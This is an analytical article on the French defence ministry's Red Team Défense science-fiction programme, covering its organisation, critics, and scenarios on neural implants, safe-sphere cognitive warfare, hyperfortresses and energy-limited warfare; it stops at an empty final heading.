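# Artificial intelligence, cognitive warfare and autonomous systems in the scenarios of Red Team Défense

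## The programme and its first scenarios, 2019–2020

Red Team Défense was a programme of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces in which science-fiction writers and illustrators imagined threats to France and its interests between 2030 and 2060. The ministry decided on the programme in the summer of 2019, presented the first results in December 2020 and published the last in June 2023. The work was divided into four yearly seasons, numbered 0 to 3, each with two public scenarios. Several ideas in them bear on current questions about artificial intelligence, including a networked brain implant for soldiers, digital communities that change what their members see, and missile defences that depend on huge systems for collecting and processing data. The writers also produced scenarios that the ministry has kept secret.

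The name refers to red teaming, in which outsiders play the enemy to expose an organisation's weaknesses. Fayet and Férey (2023), in *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary*, a briefing for the French research institute Ifri, recall a 1997 American exercise, Eligible Receiver, in which hackers from the National Security Agency got through the whole network of the Department of Defense in four days. The following year a presidential directive listed cyberattacks among the threats to the country. The French programme used the term more broadly, since its writers made up wars decades away rather than attacking an existing network or plan. According to Fayet and Férey, some people found the label confusing, but the programme's creators defended it because they wanted the wider meaning. A penetration test shows whether attackers can get in, but nobody can check a story about 2050 in that way.

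### How the ministry made a scenario

The Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID), which the ministry had set up only in September 2018, directed the programme. The defence staff, the procurement directorate, and the directorate for international relations and strategy joined it in the 2019 decision. Much of what the public knows about the arrangement comes from AID's director, Emmanuel Chiva, whom deputies questioned on 6 October 2021 for an inquiry into national resilience. The Assemblée nationale published the transcript as *Audition de M. Emmanuel Chiva, directeur de l’Agence de l’innovation de défense* (2021).

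The agency needed a contractor to run the work and authors to do it. The call for tenders, reprinted in Theatrum Belli's *Lancement de l’appel public à la concurrence*, gave authors until 15 February 2020 to send a CV and a letter. Chiva counted 1,200 replies, 600 of them usable. The Connexion's *Sci-fi writers help French army imagine wars of future* reports that ten people were chosen from more than 600 applicants, probably the same pool. They included the novelists Laurent Genefort and Romain Lucazeau, the comics artist François Schuiten and the screenwriter Xavier Dorison. Others kept their names out of the press, and Fayet and Férey note that some did so to avoid criticism for working so closely with the military. The science-fiction publisher La Volte objected that writers would do better to use their imagination on social and environmental problems. Chiva has also recalled officials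 protesting that the ministry was not there to pay for Mickey Mouse.

The contract went to Université PSL in Paris. By its own account, PSL was responsible for recruitment and coordination, and it brought in researchers from its laboratories. Participants worked in teams named after colours. The red team consisted of writers and artists with no military experience. The blue team, made up of officers, procurement engineers and the ministry's strategists, advised the writers as they worked and then had to propose responses to what they invented. A purple team of academics supplied expertise, and two smaller teams, black and white, handled coordination and scientific advice.

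From season 1 on, the red team proposed four themes and the military side picked two. For season 1 it chose "massive asymmetry" and "a world of decoys". Authors with security clearance then wrote the scenarios in secret, meeting scientists and officers during the work. In spring or summer they presented the scenarios to the minister, who decided whether to declassify them. Nicolas Minvielle, one of the organisers, said the brief was to play the villains and imagine scenarios in which French forces lose. He also collected film clips for what he called detoxification sessions, because most of the authors and designers kept falling back on plots from American cinema.

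Chiva told the deputies that the blue team neither controlled nor censored the writers and only steered them towards subjects of interest. However, Michaud (2025), in *Le programme Red Team de l'armée française*, the fullest study by someone outside the project, reports that the writers had to press the military for permission to write about space. He also quotes one of them worrying in April 2022, after two years of briefings, "I speak their language now." Outsiders who have learned to reason like the organisation are less useful as outsiders, and the programme's method encourages this by giving the writers expert knowledge so that officers will take their stories seriously.

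### The case for fiction without probabilities

Three of the organisers, Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), set out their reasons in *La Red Team Défense*. They start from how long military engineering takes. A submarine that carries nuclear missiles takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty, so one conceived in 2022 will have to face the conflicts of the 2070s, and somebody has to think about those conflicts now. Yet military forecasting has a poor record, and they cite a history of the American army's efforts since 1945 in which most projections failed. They blame both the uncertainty of the future and the forecasters, who anchor on their own experience. Many forecasting methods also give most weight to past events, which makes them bad at predicting breaks with the past.

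Their remedy is to stop trying to reduce the uncertainty. The writers take one or more hypotheses that the institution has treated as unthinkable and follow the consequences to an extreme case, without assigning it a probability. The aim is to widen the range of futures that officers consider, and a scenario succeeds if it starts a discussion that would not otherwise have happened.

The scenario must still meet one strict constraint, plausibility. Roussié and colleagues argue that the officers will otherwise spend the whole meeting disputing whether such a thing could happen and never discuss what they would do about it. Colas, who works at AID, made the same point in an essay for *Entre virtuel et réel*, an issue of the French army's journal Inflexions, writing that without credibility the people in the room cannot imagine themselves in the story. The organisers also commissioned films,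 illustrations and 3D models to appeal to the audience's feelings as well as its reason.

This approach has considerable merit, since a planner who considers only likely wars will miss the unlikely one that matters. But refusing to assign probabilities has a drawback that the organisers hardly discuss. A ministry with limited money must decide what to prepare for first, and it cannot rank a set of extreme cases that have no weights. Calling the cases plausible does not help, because many incompatible futures are plausible. Thomas Gassilloud, the inquiry's rapporteur, came close to this objection when he asked Chiva whether the red team meant to assess all threats or to look at the most probable ones. Chiva replied that DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds only projects with more than an 80 percent chance of failing, and that it was too early to draw general lessons. He defended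 pursuing unlikely possibilities but did not explain how to choose among them. In practice the blue team made that choice, and its reasoning is secret.

### What became of the results

At the same hearing, another deputy, Fabien Gouttefarde, asked how a story about 2060 leads to a study today. Chiva answered that the blue team's responses to the scenario under discussion were classified, but he disclosed that AID was paying for one study, begun in 2021, to counter a threat from a classified scenario. The agency would assess the benefits after the third season. Colas wrote the following year that some projects were under way but had to stay secret because they might reveal French weaknesses. Both men ran the programme, and neither gave any information that an outsider could check.

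A few traces of the programme's influence are public. In *Le renseignement d'intérêt militaire dans les safe spheres*, a research note from an army think tank, Micheletti (2022) starts from the season 1 scenario about closed digital communities and works out what army intelligence would need in a world where people no longer share a perception of reality. The organisers hoped for this kind of use, here at the level of a staff paper. Chiva also told the deputies that he worried more about the manipulation of information than about high-intensity war, because new AI techniques can show "a reality that does not exist". Strategists treat such manipulation as part of cognitive warfare, which targets how people perceive, reason and decide as well as what they are told.

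Fayet and Férey, drawing on interviews in the ministry, give the programme a mixed assessment. The ministry's forecasters widely agreed that it had "opened the chakras" of the hierarchy and drawn attention to neglected subjects such as the environment and cognitive warfare. Citing an interview at AID, Fayet and Férey also call it a marketing tool. The scenarios had not reached the whole ministry. Some readers found 2030–2060 too remote because nothing connected the present to the world of the story, though Fayet and Férey attribute this to a gap in French planning at ten to fifteen years rather than to the writers. The published scenarios also name no real adversary because, according to Michaud, the organisers wanted to avoid a diplomatic incident. Fayet and Férey think this makes it harder for officers to connect the stories with what they already know about competitors. Other countries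 that practise red teaming do not take this precaution.

Michaud's paper is more theoretical and examines how publishing a prediction affects the thing predicted. Philosophers call an utterance performative when saying it helps to bring something about, as a promise does. Much corporate science fiction is meant to work this way. A firm depicts a product so that people will want it and engineers will build it. Michaud argues that Red Team Défense aims for the opposite effect, describing a future in order to prevent it, which he calls dysperformativity.

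Michaud then distinguishes a story's setting from its invented technology. The setting, with its dates and political crises, seldom comes true, and the organisers are happy when it does not. But engineers do pick up devices from fiction, so a scenario that warns against a war may also promote the machine used to fight it. His example is the skill implant of season 3. He says authors openly avoided inventing futuristic weapons for fear of seeming to take part in something deadly. The call for tenders had been for something closer to inventing weapons, namely classified work that would guide innovation by imagining "disruptive" military capabilities.

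Michaud also asks whether a flood of imagined dangers could mislead the staff or waste its time, whether enemies might borrow the plots, and whether frightened citizens might come to suspect the army of inflating threats to raise its budget. No evidence settles these questions. A worse problem is that the programme's central bet cannot visibly fail. If floating pirate states never appear, the scenario may have prevented them, or they may never have been coming. But the programme cost only a little over €2 million, at a time when AID's yearly budget was rising towards €1 billion, so a single useful study might justify the expense. The public cannot tell whether there was one. A researcher writing for PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, found no critical debate about the programme in France or abroad.

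### P-Nation

AID presented Season 0, a demonstration for the public, online on 4 December 2020. Its two stories, P-Nation and Barbaresques 3.0 (Barbary Pirates 3.0 in Université PSL's English), are both about pirates. Denis-Rémis and Minvielle provide maps of the stories' shared world in the accompanying booklet, *Les nouveaux pirates*. By 2050, coastal megacities have spread over the water. Pirate zones, each with a "lily-pad city", lie near some of them. Another map shows the migrations caused by rising seas and spreading deserts.

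In P-Nation, ecological disasters multiply in the 2030s and millions of people leave home, many of them for countries whose own coasts are eroding. Governments impose an electronic chip on their citizens to keep track of everyone. By 2040 the chip holds its bearer's medical, financial and civil data, and its number serves as an identity card, a social security number and a bank account. Some people refuse it. These "chipless" and the refugees whom states have turned away gather at sea in floating shantytowns, where the first nation without a territory forms.

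The P-Nation raids the land for supplies, attacks industrial sites and practises cyberpiracy. It also makes political demands. Its target in the published story is Kourou, the space base in French Guiana, where France has built a space elevator from about 2030. Motorised cabins climb a cable 40,000 kilometres long, made of a fictional material related to graphene, with an asteroid at the far end as a counterweight. The elevator makes access to space cheap and opens the asteroids to mining, which makes it an obvious prize for people who have nothing.

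The climate half of the plot was no surprise to the ministry, whose officials seem to have taken up the subject without the novelists' help. Another institute published a report on climate change and armed forces at the ministry's request in January 2021, a month after the story appeared. Roussié and colleagues cite the report as a sign of how timely P-Nation was.

The chip is the more original half of the scenario. Once one number serves as identity, insurance and bank account, a person without it can neither prove who they are nor pay for anything, so refusing the chip comes close to leaving society. The government built the system to make its population safer, but it gives some people a reason to fight back, and Michaud reads the scenario as a threat that grows out of resistance to a radical security policy. He also hopes the army will not take the wrong lesson from it and decide to chip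 people en masse, which is the plainest example of his worry about invented technologies.

### Barbary Pirates 3.0 and the NeTAM implant

In the second story, the French forces themselves carry the chip in their heads. NeTAM stands for Neuro Terre Air Mer, "neuro land air sea". In the fiction, the ministry develops it from 2026 with the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and private partners, building on technology from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Operational deployment begins in 2032, and the first civilian uses follow in 2034. According to the booklet, its purpose is to make up for human failings and improve performance.

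Every connected soldier has an implant, and the implants form a network. An implant can load data for immediate use, in what the booklet calls an activation sequence, or store it for later. It can also delete data from past operations when that data is no longer useful. Denis-Rémis and Minvielle refer here to data, not to the soldier's own memories.

Several functions rest on this base. NeTAM assists connected units in their decisions and actions, and a secure database continuously sends them information about the situation around them. NeTAM also improves the soldier's perception and handling of stress. It carries data both ways between person and machine and lets the soldier take control of equipment nearby or at a distance. It also records what the booklet calls a "double testimony", one live and one deferred, one objective and one subjective, which the army archives for later use.

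In Michaud's summary of the story, hackers enter the NeTAM system and take control of military equipment. The Connexion adds that these pirates are rich and technically able, and that they hide their identities behind deepfakes, which are convincing synthetic images of other people. Ministère des Armées (2022), announcing the book of the scenarios, also highlighted the hacking of neural implants. In the scenario itself, then, NeTAM's weakness is intrusion. This is serious because the implants also steer machines, so someone who enters the network may reach both the soldiers' information and their weapons.

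This danger differs from that of an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Under NeTAM a person gives the orders, but in Barbary Pirates 3.0 it may be the wrong person. A rule that only required human control of weapons would not have stopped the attack.

Two other functions look risky from the booklet's description alone. The first is help with decisions, which is hard to separate from influence over them when it comes from a database that somebody else maintains and reaches the soldier inside the head. A soldier under fire has little chance to question it. The second is archiving operations and deleting data from them, which gives great power to whoever decides what has become useless. The recording could help an investigator establish what happened in a strike, but the deletion could remove what the soldier had been shown beforehand,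 which may be what the investigator needs most.

Real devices did far less. *Le soldat augmenté au prisme de l'interface cerveau-machine* (Guérin, 2023), a research note for the army, opens with a case that Wired reported in 2015. Jan Scheuermann, who was paralysed in all four limbs, had flown an F-35 fighter in a simulator by thought, through a sensor with 96 microelectrodes in the motor cortex. Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024, used it to move a cursor and play chess. Both cases correspond to a single item on the NeTAM list, the control of equipment, and in both the useful signal ran from the brain to the machine. Giving a soldier a running account of the battlefield would require a rich signal in the other direction, which is a separate problem.

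In civilian life, France's Agence de la biomédecine also warns that people could misuse brain implants for surveillance or to manipulate behaviour, and that access based on income would widen existing inequalities. In the armed forces, a defence ethics committee handles the question. Chiva said in a Franceinfo report, reposted by SD Québec (2022), that the committee exists to set "red lines". By the time season 0 appeared in December 2020, it had drawn several in its opinion on the augmented soldier, which the ministry published that month. The committee allowed research to continue so that France would not fall behind other armies, but ruled out augmentations that would weaken a soldier's control over the use of force, free will or sense of humanity, or hinder the return to civilian life.

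Remote control of equipment through an implant might pass that test, provided the soldier remained in control. The hackers in Barbary Pirates 3.0 take that control away. Decision aids such as NeTAM are harder to judge. The committee distinguishes between informing a soldier's will and replacing it, and it would be difficult for an observer, or even the soldier, to tell which the device had done in the case of a given order.

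## Cognitive war between virtual communities, 2021

In Barbary Pirates 3.0, soldiers follow the war through an implant. In "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold", one of the two public scenarios of season 1, most civilians in Europe choose to experience the world through similar technology. The French army has to evacuate a flooded and possibly infected city whose inhabitants no longer agree on what is in front of them. According to Université PSL's press release *Red Team Défense* (8 July 2021), eight writers and artists devised the season's scenarios, among them the crime novelist DOA and Virginie Tournay, a sociologist and research director at the CNRS. *Chronique d'une mort culturelle annoncée* (Tournay, Genefort and Lucazeau, 2021) is the print version of the story and includes a chronology from 2020 to 2050 and contributions signed Captain Numericus and Colonel Hermès.

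### How a safe sphere works

In the story, a new kind of online community appears in the 2020s, with members who share a profession, religion, neighbourhood, passion or conviction. Michaud, who lists the programme's imaginary technologies, counts nearly 2,000 of these communities by 2033. They develop into safe spheres, digital bubbles that change what their members perceive through augmented reality, which adds computer-generated images or sounds to a person's real surroundings.

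Micheletti, citing an interview with Marie Roussié, one of the organisers, writes that members connect through glasses, ear inserts or chips under the skin. The sphere alters what they perceive as they move through the world. Some spheres turn daily life into a game, while others add sacred elements or erase things that might offend. Most exist for business, play or education, and only a radical minority aims to harm the army or paralyse its work. By 2040, 90 percent of Europeans belong to a sphere and no longer share a common reality.

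A sphere goes further than a personalised news feed. People who doubt what a feed tells them about their street can look outside, but a sphere changes what they see there. Erasing things seems more dangerous than adding them, because an added figure may look out of place, while people have nothing to alert them to an erased warning sign. Somebody outside the sphere could point out the missing sign, but by 2040 nearly everyone has a sphere, and a member of one is no more neutral than a member of another.

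AI's role in the filtering is less clear. PSL's synopses, Michaud's list and Micheletti's summary all describe what the spheres do to perception, but none of them specifies the technique. A device that erases an object from view must first recognise it, as fast as the wearer turns to look, and with present technology this would be done with machine vision. That is an engineering inference, however, and does not establish what the writers had in mind. The explicit links to AI come from people who discussed the scenario afterwards. Chiva referred to the scenario when he warned the deputies about AI, and Micheletti brought up fake videos and machine-written messages.

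The army also has its own sphere, which commanders can split into smaller communities to limit the damage from hacking. Soldiers inside it have no access to the dissident spheres around them. A film made for the scenario shows a soldier just back from a mission who suffers from seeing too much at once. Roussié and colleagues describe how she has had dead bodies and advertisements for a holiday paradise in the same field of view. Civilians' spheres, by contrast, can hide things from them.

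### The crisis in Grande-City

The main events take place in Grande-City (Big City in the English synopsis, Université PSL's *Red Team Defense*), where the state is giving way to the spheres and the population has split into blocs. A once-in-a-century flood has already devastated the city when, on 12 October 2045 (the date given by Micheletti), somebody carries out a biological attack at its centre. PSL's release also describes a bioterrorist attack, although its plot summary refers to the threat of one. Either way, the fear of infection is enough to drive what follows.

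Within hours France launches Operation Omanyd to bring its nationals home. Between 14 and 20 October the army sets up six evacuation points outside the city. Many of these nationals object to the conditions of the evacuation, and some distrust the soldiers. False stories circulate everywhere and the media attack the operation. Meanwhile the rival spheres fight what PSL calls a cognitive war, full of garbled information and defamation. On 20 October a flotilla of ferries carries the evacuees as far as a place named Voude, where people from the mainland who fear contagion come out in boats to stop them from landing. The evacuees reach France in November under a strict protocol.

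An evacuation depends on people believing a few facts, such as where the danger is and which road is open. In Micheletti's summary, the inhabitants of Grande-City have become unable to "hear" official statements. Repeating the message more loudly would not help if a sphere can drown it out or remove it. The soldiers also lack reliable information on the ground, which PSL lists among their main problems. They must find people whose surroundings they cannot see and persuade them to leave.

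Some of the conflict would exist even without the spheres. PSL describes the evacuees as potentially infected, so the people in the boats have a real reason to be afraid. If everyone saw the same harbour, the evacuees would still want to land and many residents would still want to keep them out. A shared reality makes it easier to argue about such a conflict, but somebody still has to decide who bears the risk. Three months after the release, Chiva compared the covid-19 crisis to one of the programme's scenarios, without saying which, according to Assemblée nationale records. During that pandemic, too, people disagreed about who should carry the burden as well as about the facts.

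The last part of the story begins in 2047 with Operation "Secure the Real", meant to bring the zones of alternative reality under control. In PSL's account, the French army helps the former authorities reduce the spheres' influence over the local population. In 2050 the most virulent spheres are still running, and disabling them will take several more years.

The summaries differ on which operation the European Union mandated. PSL links the mandate to the 2045 evacuation and, in its English text, describes the army as acting "by order of" the Union. Micheletti, who cites the programme's own presentation video, links it to the 2047 operation. The Union could have authorised both operations, but neither summary confirms the other. In both summaries, the army acts at least once under a civilian mandate from outside France, which matters for the main criticism of the scenario.

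### Cognitive warfare in NATO and French military writing

The writers were working with an idea then current among officers. On 21 June 2021, seventeen days before PSL released the scenarios, NATO's Innovation Hub and a French engineering school held the alliance's first scientific meeting on cognitive warfare, in Bordeaux, with support from the French defence staff, a partner in Red Team Défense. *Cognitive Warfare* (Claverie, Prébot and Du Cluzel, 2021) collects the papers and defines the subject as the meeting point of cyberpsychology, weaponised neuroscience and online influence. Its practitioners try to alter how people perceive and reason about the world, to steer their decisions and gain a strategic advantage. The targets can be individuals or groups, and the definition extends to artificial intelligence where people and machines work together.

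General Philippe Montocchio, the French deputy director of NATO's office for scientific collaboration, predicted in the foreword that such methods would become permanent and erase the boundary between peace and crisis. Montocchio listed several trends behind this, including the fragmentation of the world into communities of interest, the starting point of the Red Team story. In the preface, another French general, André Lanata, pointed out that commanders have always used deception and that digital networks have multiplied the opportunities for it. The volume also has a chapter on whether NATO should add a sixth domain of operations.

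The scenario departs from the NATO definition of cognitive warfare given by Claverie and colleagues, in which somebody alters other people's perception for strategic gain. Companies and communities build most safe spheres for ordinary reasons, and members join because they like them, so the inhabitants of Grande-City have already lost their common reality by the time anyone attacks it. The story is therefore mainly about a vulnerability that a society creates for itself, which the hostile groups only exploit. French discussion of real campaigns has a similar theme. At a roundtable reported in InCyber's *Cognitive warfare and the brutalization of the information arena*, Guy-Philippe Goldstein, who teaches at the School of Economic Warfare, described existing social divisions as "highly conducive to cognitive action".

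Valette (2024), in *Guerre cognitive, culture et récit national*, distinguishes attacks by how long they last. An attack can destabilise a person in minutes or hours, shift a community's opinion over days or months, and subvert a whole society over decades. In Grande-City, the rumours take effect in days, but the spheres have been dividing people for about twenty years. A defence that looks only for hostile messages would catch the rumours but miss this slower division.

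Valette, a linguist, proposes that a country's shared story about itself should be central to its defence, although that defence has yet to be invented. Micheletti similarly ends the summary of the scenario by asking how to recover a sense of the general interest and of a common destiny. Valette also recognises that the remedy may fail, because many people in France already suspect the national story of being state propaganda, and it competes with the stories of online and religious communities. If a government answered the safe spheres with an official national story, their members might see it as the owner of another sphere.

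### What an army analyst made of it

Micheletti's March 2022 note is the most detailed public attempt to turn the scenario into military requirements. The note is not an official position of the army, according to a notice on its first page.

Her first concern is data overload. Army intelligence staff work in a cycle of setting priorities, searching, analysing and passing on the results, and the volume of data is already overwhelming this process. She cites a forecast of 175 zettabytes per second by 2025. This must be a slip, since the usual forecast is 175 zettabytes for the whole year, but her concern does not depend on the number. In the scenario's terms, the data arriving through the military sphere could paralyse a soldier sent to gather information from people.

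The data may also be false. Micheletti writes that companies and non-state groups have powerful tools for manipulating information, including deepfakes and messages composed by AI. In a hearing of the 2025–26 session at the Assemblée nationale, a speaker described fabricated images and invented statements attributed to politicians in campaigns against France. Micheletti adds, in one sentence, that AI applications could themselves become targets if an adversary tampers with their data. This complicates the rest of the note, because an army with too much to read will want software to do the sorting, and an enemy who corrupts the sorting does not have to deceive each analyst separately.

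The army would find the spheres by analysing users' connections and the data passing between them. In the scenario passage Micheletti quotes, each sphere appears on a map, spread out according to where its users are, and big-data processing colours it more strongly as more data flows through it. Other layers could show ideas and rumours, all on a moving 3D model of the terrain. Drones and robots would collect some of the signals, and soldiers and vehicles would carry miniature sensors to pick up those from nearby glasses, ear inserts and chips.

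This would tell a commander where people are and which communities they belong to, which the officers of Operation Omanyd badly need to know. It would also involve intercepting the devices of the civilians they have come to rescue. Some of those civilians already distrust the army, and would probably be harder to evacuate if they discovered the sensors. Micheletti observes that people in this future give up more personal information to enter their spheres, and that authoritarian governments use such data to control populations, but she does not set limits for the French sensors.

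Mapping a sphere would not show the army what its members see, so Micheletti suggests infiltrating it with avatars controlled by undercover agents. She compares them to clandestine resistance networks, such as the Gladio network in Italy after the Second World War, and to an American special-forces concept for preparing resistance to an occupier. She writes that collecting information goes together with influence, and her proposals include feeding false information to enemy media in the virtual world. Montocchio had asked in the NATO volume whether an alliance of democracies could officially adopt disinformation, a method he considered acceptable to totalitarian states. Micheletti's proposal assumes that it could in this setting. This would be risky in Grande-City, because if someone exposed a false story from the army, the evacuees would have good reason to doubt the army even when it told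 the truth.

To store the data, Micheletti wants a sovereign cloud (remote storage and computing under French control), with smaller data stores close to the fighting in case communications fail. She notes that China controls much of the supply chain for digital equipment, which gives it privileged access to the physical layer of networks.

She says the way to destroy a sphere depends on where its data is stored. If the data is in a large data centre, the army has a clear target for a cyberattack. But companies might instead sell each household a box that stores its own part of the sphere and shares it directly with other boxes. With no centre to attack, the army would need physical operations, cyberattacks, probably electronic warfare, and influence over the users. Under that design, "Secure the Real" could involve equipment in many private homes, which would help to explain why it takes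 years.

### Sangar's objection

The political scientist Eric Sangar finds the whole premise troubling. In *How military forecasting projects can promote exceptionalist militarism*, published in the journal Security Dialogue, Sangar (2025) analysed the programme as an attempt to shape public opinion. In a summary for PRIO that November, *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, Sangar (2025) uses the safe spheres as the leading example. On his reading, the spheres dissolve society, civilian institutions can do nothing, and the army reunites the nation as the last bastion of stability, which teaches the public that only soldiers can save a divided country.

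Sangar calls this a securitizing move, a term from security studies for presenting a problem as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept measures it would otherwise refuse. The result could be "exceptionalist militarism", in which armed forces justify an extraordinary expansion of their influence by claiming that only they can meet such threats. France has kept its army under firm civilian control since a failed coup at the end of the Algerian war. Sangar sees that control under strain, and cites the chief of the defence staff who resigned in 2017 after a public dispute with the president over the budget. In 2021, the year of the scenario, retired generals published an open letter that warned of civilisational collapse and blamed civilian leaders for the country's fragmentation.

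The plot supports only part of this. The army does not reunite anyone by the end, since the worst spheres are still running in 2050. During the evacuation it is short of information, unpopular with many of the people it is rescuing and stuck behind a line of hostile boats, difficulties that a writer who wanted to glorify the army could have left out. PSL also describes Omanyd as an *opération extérieure*, the French term for a deployment abroad, which makes Grande-City a poor stand-in for France. The army is there under a mandate, first to evacuate people and later to help authorities who asked for it.

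The criticism would still hold without a happy ending. The civilian state gives way to the spheres, and its former authorities then turn to soldiers to change how the population perceives the world. A mandate would make this lawful, but it would not make it a normal military task. Somebody would have to decide which spheres count as virulent, and because religious communities also have spheres, that decision would raise questions about freedom of belief. Michaud draws the milder lesson that states should regulate alternative realities for security reasons. Civilian lawmakers could do that in the 2020s or 2030s, long before an army was needed.

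Roussié and colleagues, who helped organise the project, describe the task as imagining a plausible future "que l'on ne veut pas voir". The French can mean a future that nobody wants to see happen, or one that people refuse to look at. The minister, Florence Parly, had used similar words, but emphasised blind spots, when she asked the writers to scout paths that the ministry had missed or did not want to see. Chiva told the deputies more directly that the scenarios should help those responsible for the response to speed up some projects and drop others, to avoid the situations in the stories.

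The organisers' statement rebuts the claim that the ministry is promoting safe spheres, but Sangar does not make that claim. Even when a story is meant as a warning about a disaster, its audience can learn from it whom to call if the disaster happens. The statement also leaves it unclear whether "Secure the Real" is part of the future that France should avoid or the recommended way out. The ministry's classified responses might settle this.

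Sangar points out that the book of the first scenarios became a bestseller and that major French media praised it as plausible. American and British defence bodies have commissioned similar fiction, but Sangar considers the French programme unusual in how deliberately it addressed a mass audience. Sales and good reviews show that the stories reached people, but not whether readers came to accept a larger political role for the army. A survey of readers before and after they read the book would test that claim better.

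## Hyperfortresses, energy and skill implants, 2021–2023

The other public scenario of season 1, "The Sublime Porte Reopens", is about a war between states with ancient names. In Université PSL's synopsis, a nationalist junta takes power in Troy after a period of instability in the Mediterranean, and its officers begin to threaten outlying cities. The Ionians and Thracians rearm with help from Carthage, which invests heavily in a campaign called Salambo to line Europe's eastern border with impenetrable defences. The names are a thin disguise, since the Sublime Porte was the European term for the Ottoman government and the ruins of Troy are in Turkey. *Quand l’armure ne fait pas le soldat* (Minvielle and Wathelet, 2023), an article on how the programme used fiction, quotes an Amazon customer who gave up on the first book and complained about its invented countries and lack of technical detail.

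### Why the war freezes

According to The Connexion's *French sci-fi writers imagine future wars so the army can prepare*, the scenario extends two existing trends, towards more efficient drones and faster missiles. Fast missiles leave a defender little time to react, and drones can arrive in greater numbers than the defender can shoot down. An army that faces both therefore has to keep its people and equipment behind several layers of protection that work all the time.

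The warring parties in the story therefore build networks that combine detection with protection, known by the end of the 2040s as hyperfortresses. A hyperfortress protects whatever is inside, but an army that wants to take ground must leave it and cross an area within range of enemy missiles. Both sides have this problem, so neither advances. The only successful strike in PSL's synopsis comes in 2043, when a Trojan attack damages a Carthaginian ship. The Ionians and Thracians strike back but fail against Troy's own network.

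Since missiles cannot get through, the combatants try cyberattacks, sabotage and spies. A hyperfortress needs software, operators and electricity, which an attacker may be able to reach from inside or through a computer network. Then someone the synopsis does not name sets off a crude nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, and Carthage steps in to help the Ionians and Thracians.

The Connexion reports that the writers asked how anyone could resolve such a conflict, and how the fortresses would get the enormous amount of energy they need. The plot's answer to the first question is grim. Good defences on both sides make ordinary attacks pointless, which produces a stable stalemate, but only in missile warfare. The quarrel remains, so a government that wants to change the situation has a growing reason to try methods it would once have ruled out.

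### Who decides to fire

Missiles are usually called hypersonic if they fly at five times the speed of sound or faster. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers 100 kilometres in about a minute. In that time the defenders must detect it, work out where it is going, and choose and launch an interceptor early enough to meet it. If an operator took twenty seconds to approve the launch, the missile would come almost 35 kilometres closer. That might be acceptable for one missile, but nobody could approve each shot against a salvo mixed with hundreds of drones. A real hyperfortress would almost certainly have to select and engage targets by itself, under rules its commanders had approved in advance. This would make it an autonomous weapon, although most of its targets would be other machines.

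The argument rests on the speed of the weapons. PSL's synopsis does not specify which of the hyperfortress's decisions are automatic or whether a person confirms them. The best evidence of a human role comes from Minvielle and Wathelet, who describe a soldier integrated into the hyperfortress as a key actor, with augmentations that make it possible to take control of drones. The soldier wears sensors, and the system monitors the soldier's physical condition. The programme's website let visitors simulate different kinds of attack and see how the hyperfortress defended itself.

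The scenario includes a person in the system, but it is unclear from the description whether that soldier must approve missile-defence fire or only steers drones while the defences fire on their own. The difference matters most when the system makes a mistake. If the sensors mistook an airliner for a missile, a soldier with a few seconds to decide would have little to go on except the same sensors, so human approval would not be much of a check on the machine's judgement.

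The nuclear explosion may have been an attack on this dependence on electronics, but the synopsis mentions neither an electromagnetic pulse nor damage to electronics. A nuclear weapon that explodes high enough produces such a pulse, which can damage electrical equipment over a very wide area, and even a crude bomb could do this to a fortress made of sensors and computers. The synopsis places the explosion "in the atmosphere", which does not settle the question, because the widest effects come from explosions above most of the atmosphere. The bomb could equally be a warning or an attempt to draw Carthage into the war.

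In its announcement of the first book, the Ministère des Armées described a world polarised into hyperfortresses and "hyperclouds". An enemy who fed a hyperfortress false data could make it waste interceptors or miss a real attack.

The ministry was already interested in hypervelocity when the scenario appeared. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Chiva told deputies in October 2021 that AID's 2020 priorities had added hypervelocity, energy, counter-drone defence, quantum sensors and directed-energy weapons to the main subjects of 2019, which were cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and space. These priorities make the programme's themes look less surprising than its publicity does, since energy became a theme of season 2 and space a theme of season 3. In "The Sublime Porte Reopens", the writers added a political question, which was what happens once everyone has the defences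 that the engineers are working on.

### Energy and engineered nature in season 2

The ministry presented season 2 on 23 June 2022 (Ministère des Armées, 2022, *La Red Team dévoile ses nouveaux scénarios de menaces et de conflictualités*). Université PSL's *Red Team Defense announces Season 2 scenarios* summarises the plot of "After the Carbonic Night", in which rebels attack a team of scientists in the jungle and French forces must get the scientists out before the monsoon. International tensions have led to drastic regulation of energy consumption, so the soldiers have to use equipment that needs hardly any power. A hyperfortress, by contrast, needs enormous amounts. Repeated rebel attacks gradually destroy the soldiers' equipment, and they may run out of energy before they reach the scientists.

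The energy limit is therefore partly political. Rules on consumption create the shortage before the fighting starts, whereas in most war stories an army runs short because the enemy has cut its supply lines. The mission also has to be quick, and moving faster usually takes more energy, since a helicopter burns far more fuel than a column on foot. Radios, sensors and any computer that helps the soldiers make decisions would draw on the same small reserve. A commander would have to choose which of them to switch off, and an enemy could win by forcing the soldiers to keep everything on.

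Enskin, a suit that Minvielle and Wathelet call central to the scenario, captures and stores energy from the wearer's body heat and movements and from the shocks it receives. Harvesting body heat would work poorly in a jungle. A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts, but the difference between skin and air temperature limits how much of this a generator can turn into electricity. With skin at 33°C and air at 30°C, the theoretical maximum is about one percent, or one watt. Marching would produce more heat and let the suit harvest movement, but taking energy from a soldier's steps would probably make walking more tiring. Enskin could plausibly power a small radio or a few sensors, but it would not replace a vehicle's fuel.

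Chiva had said in the season's press material that the ministry hoped for "weapons that do not yet exist", but Enskin is a more cautious design. Minvielle and Wathelet admit that it may seem more conformist than the soldiers' equipment in the earlier scenarios, because the designers built it on technology already in development. They wanted to convince a military audience that the subject mattered. This followed the plausibility rule from the start of the programme, but it meant that the officers most in need of a surprise got a suit that engineers could already partly make.

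"An Ecosystem War", the season's other scenario, comes closest to depicting a technology that its makers can no longer control. People alter living things for specific purposes, the changes get out of control, and deadly green zones spread over the whole field of operations, where the army has to manage what PSL calls a "green Chernobyl". The summary of Fuchs and Denis-Rémis (2023), in the season's book, *Ces guerres qui nous attendent*, raises the question of whether states might be tempted to destabilise ecosystems with biological weapons, so the disaster may begin as a deliberate attack and still end up under nobody's control.

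### The eshu implant and the Hydra

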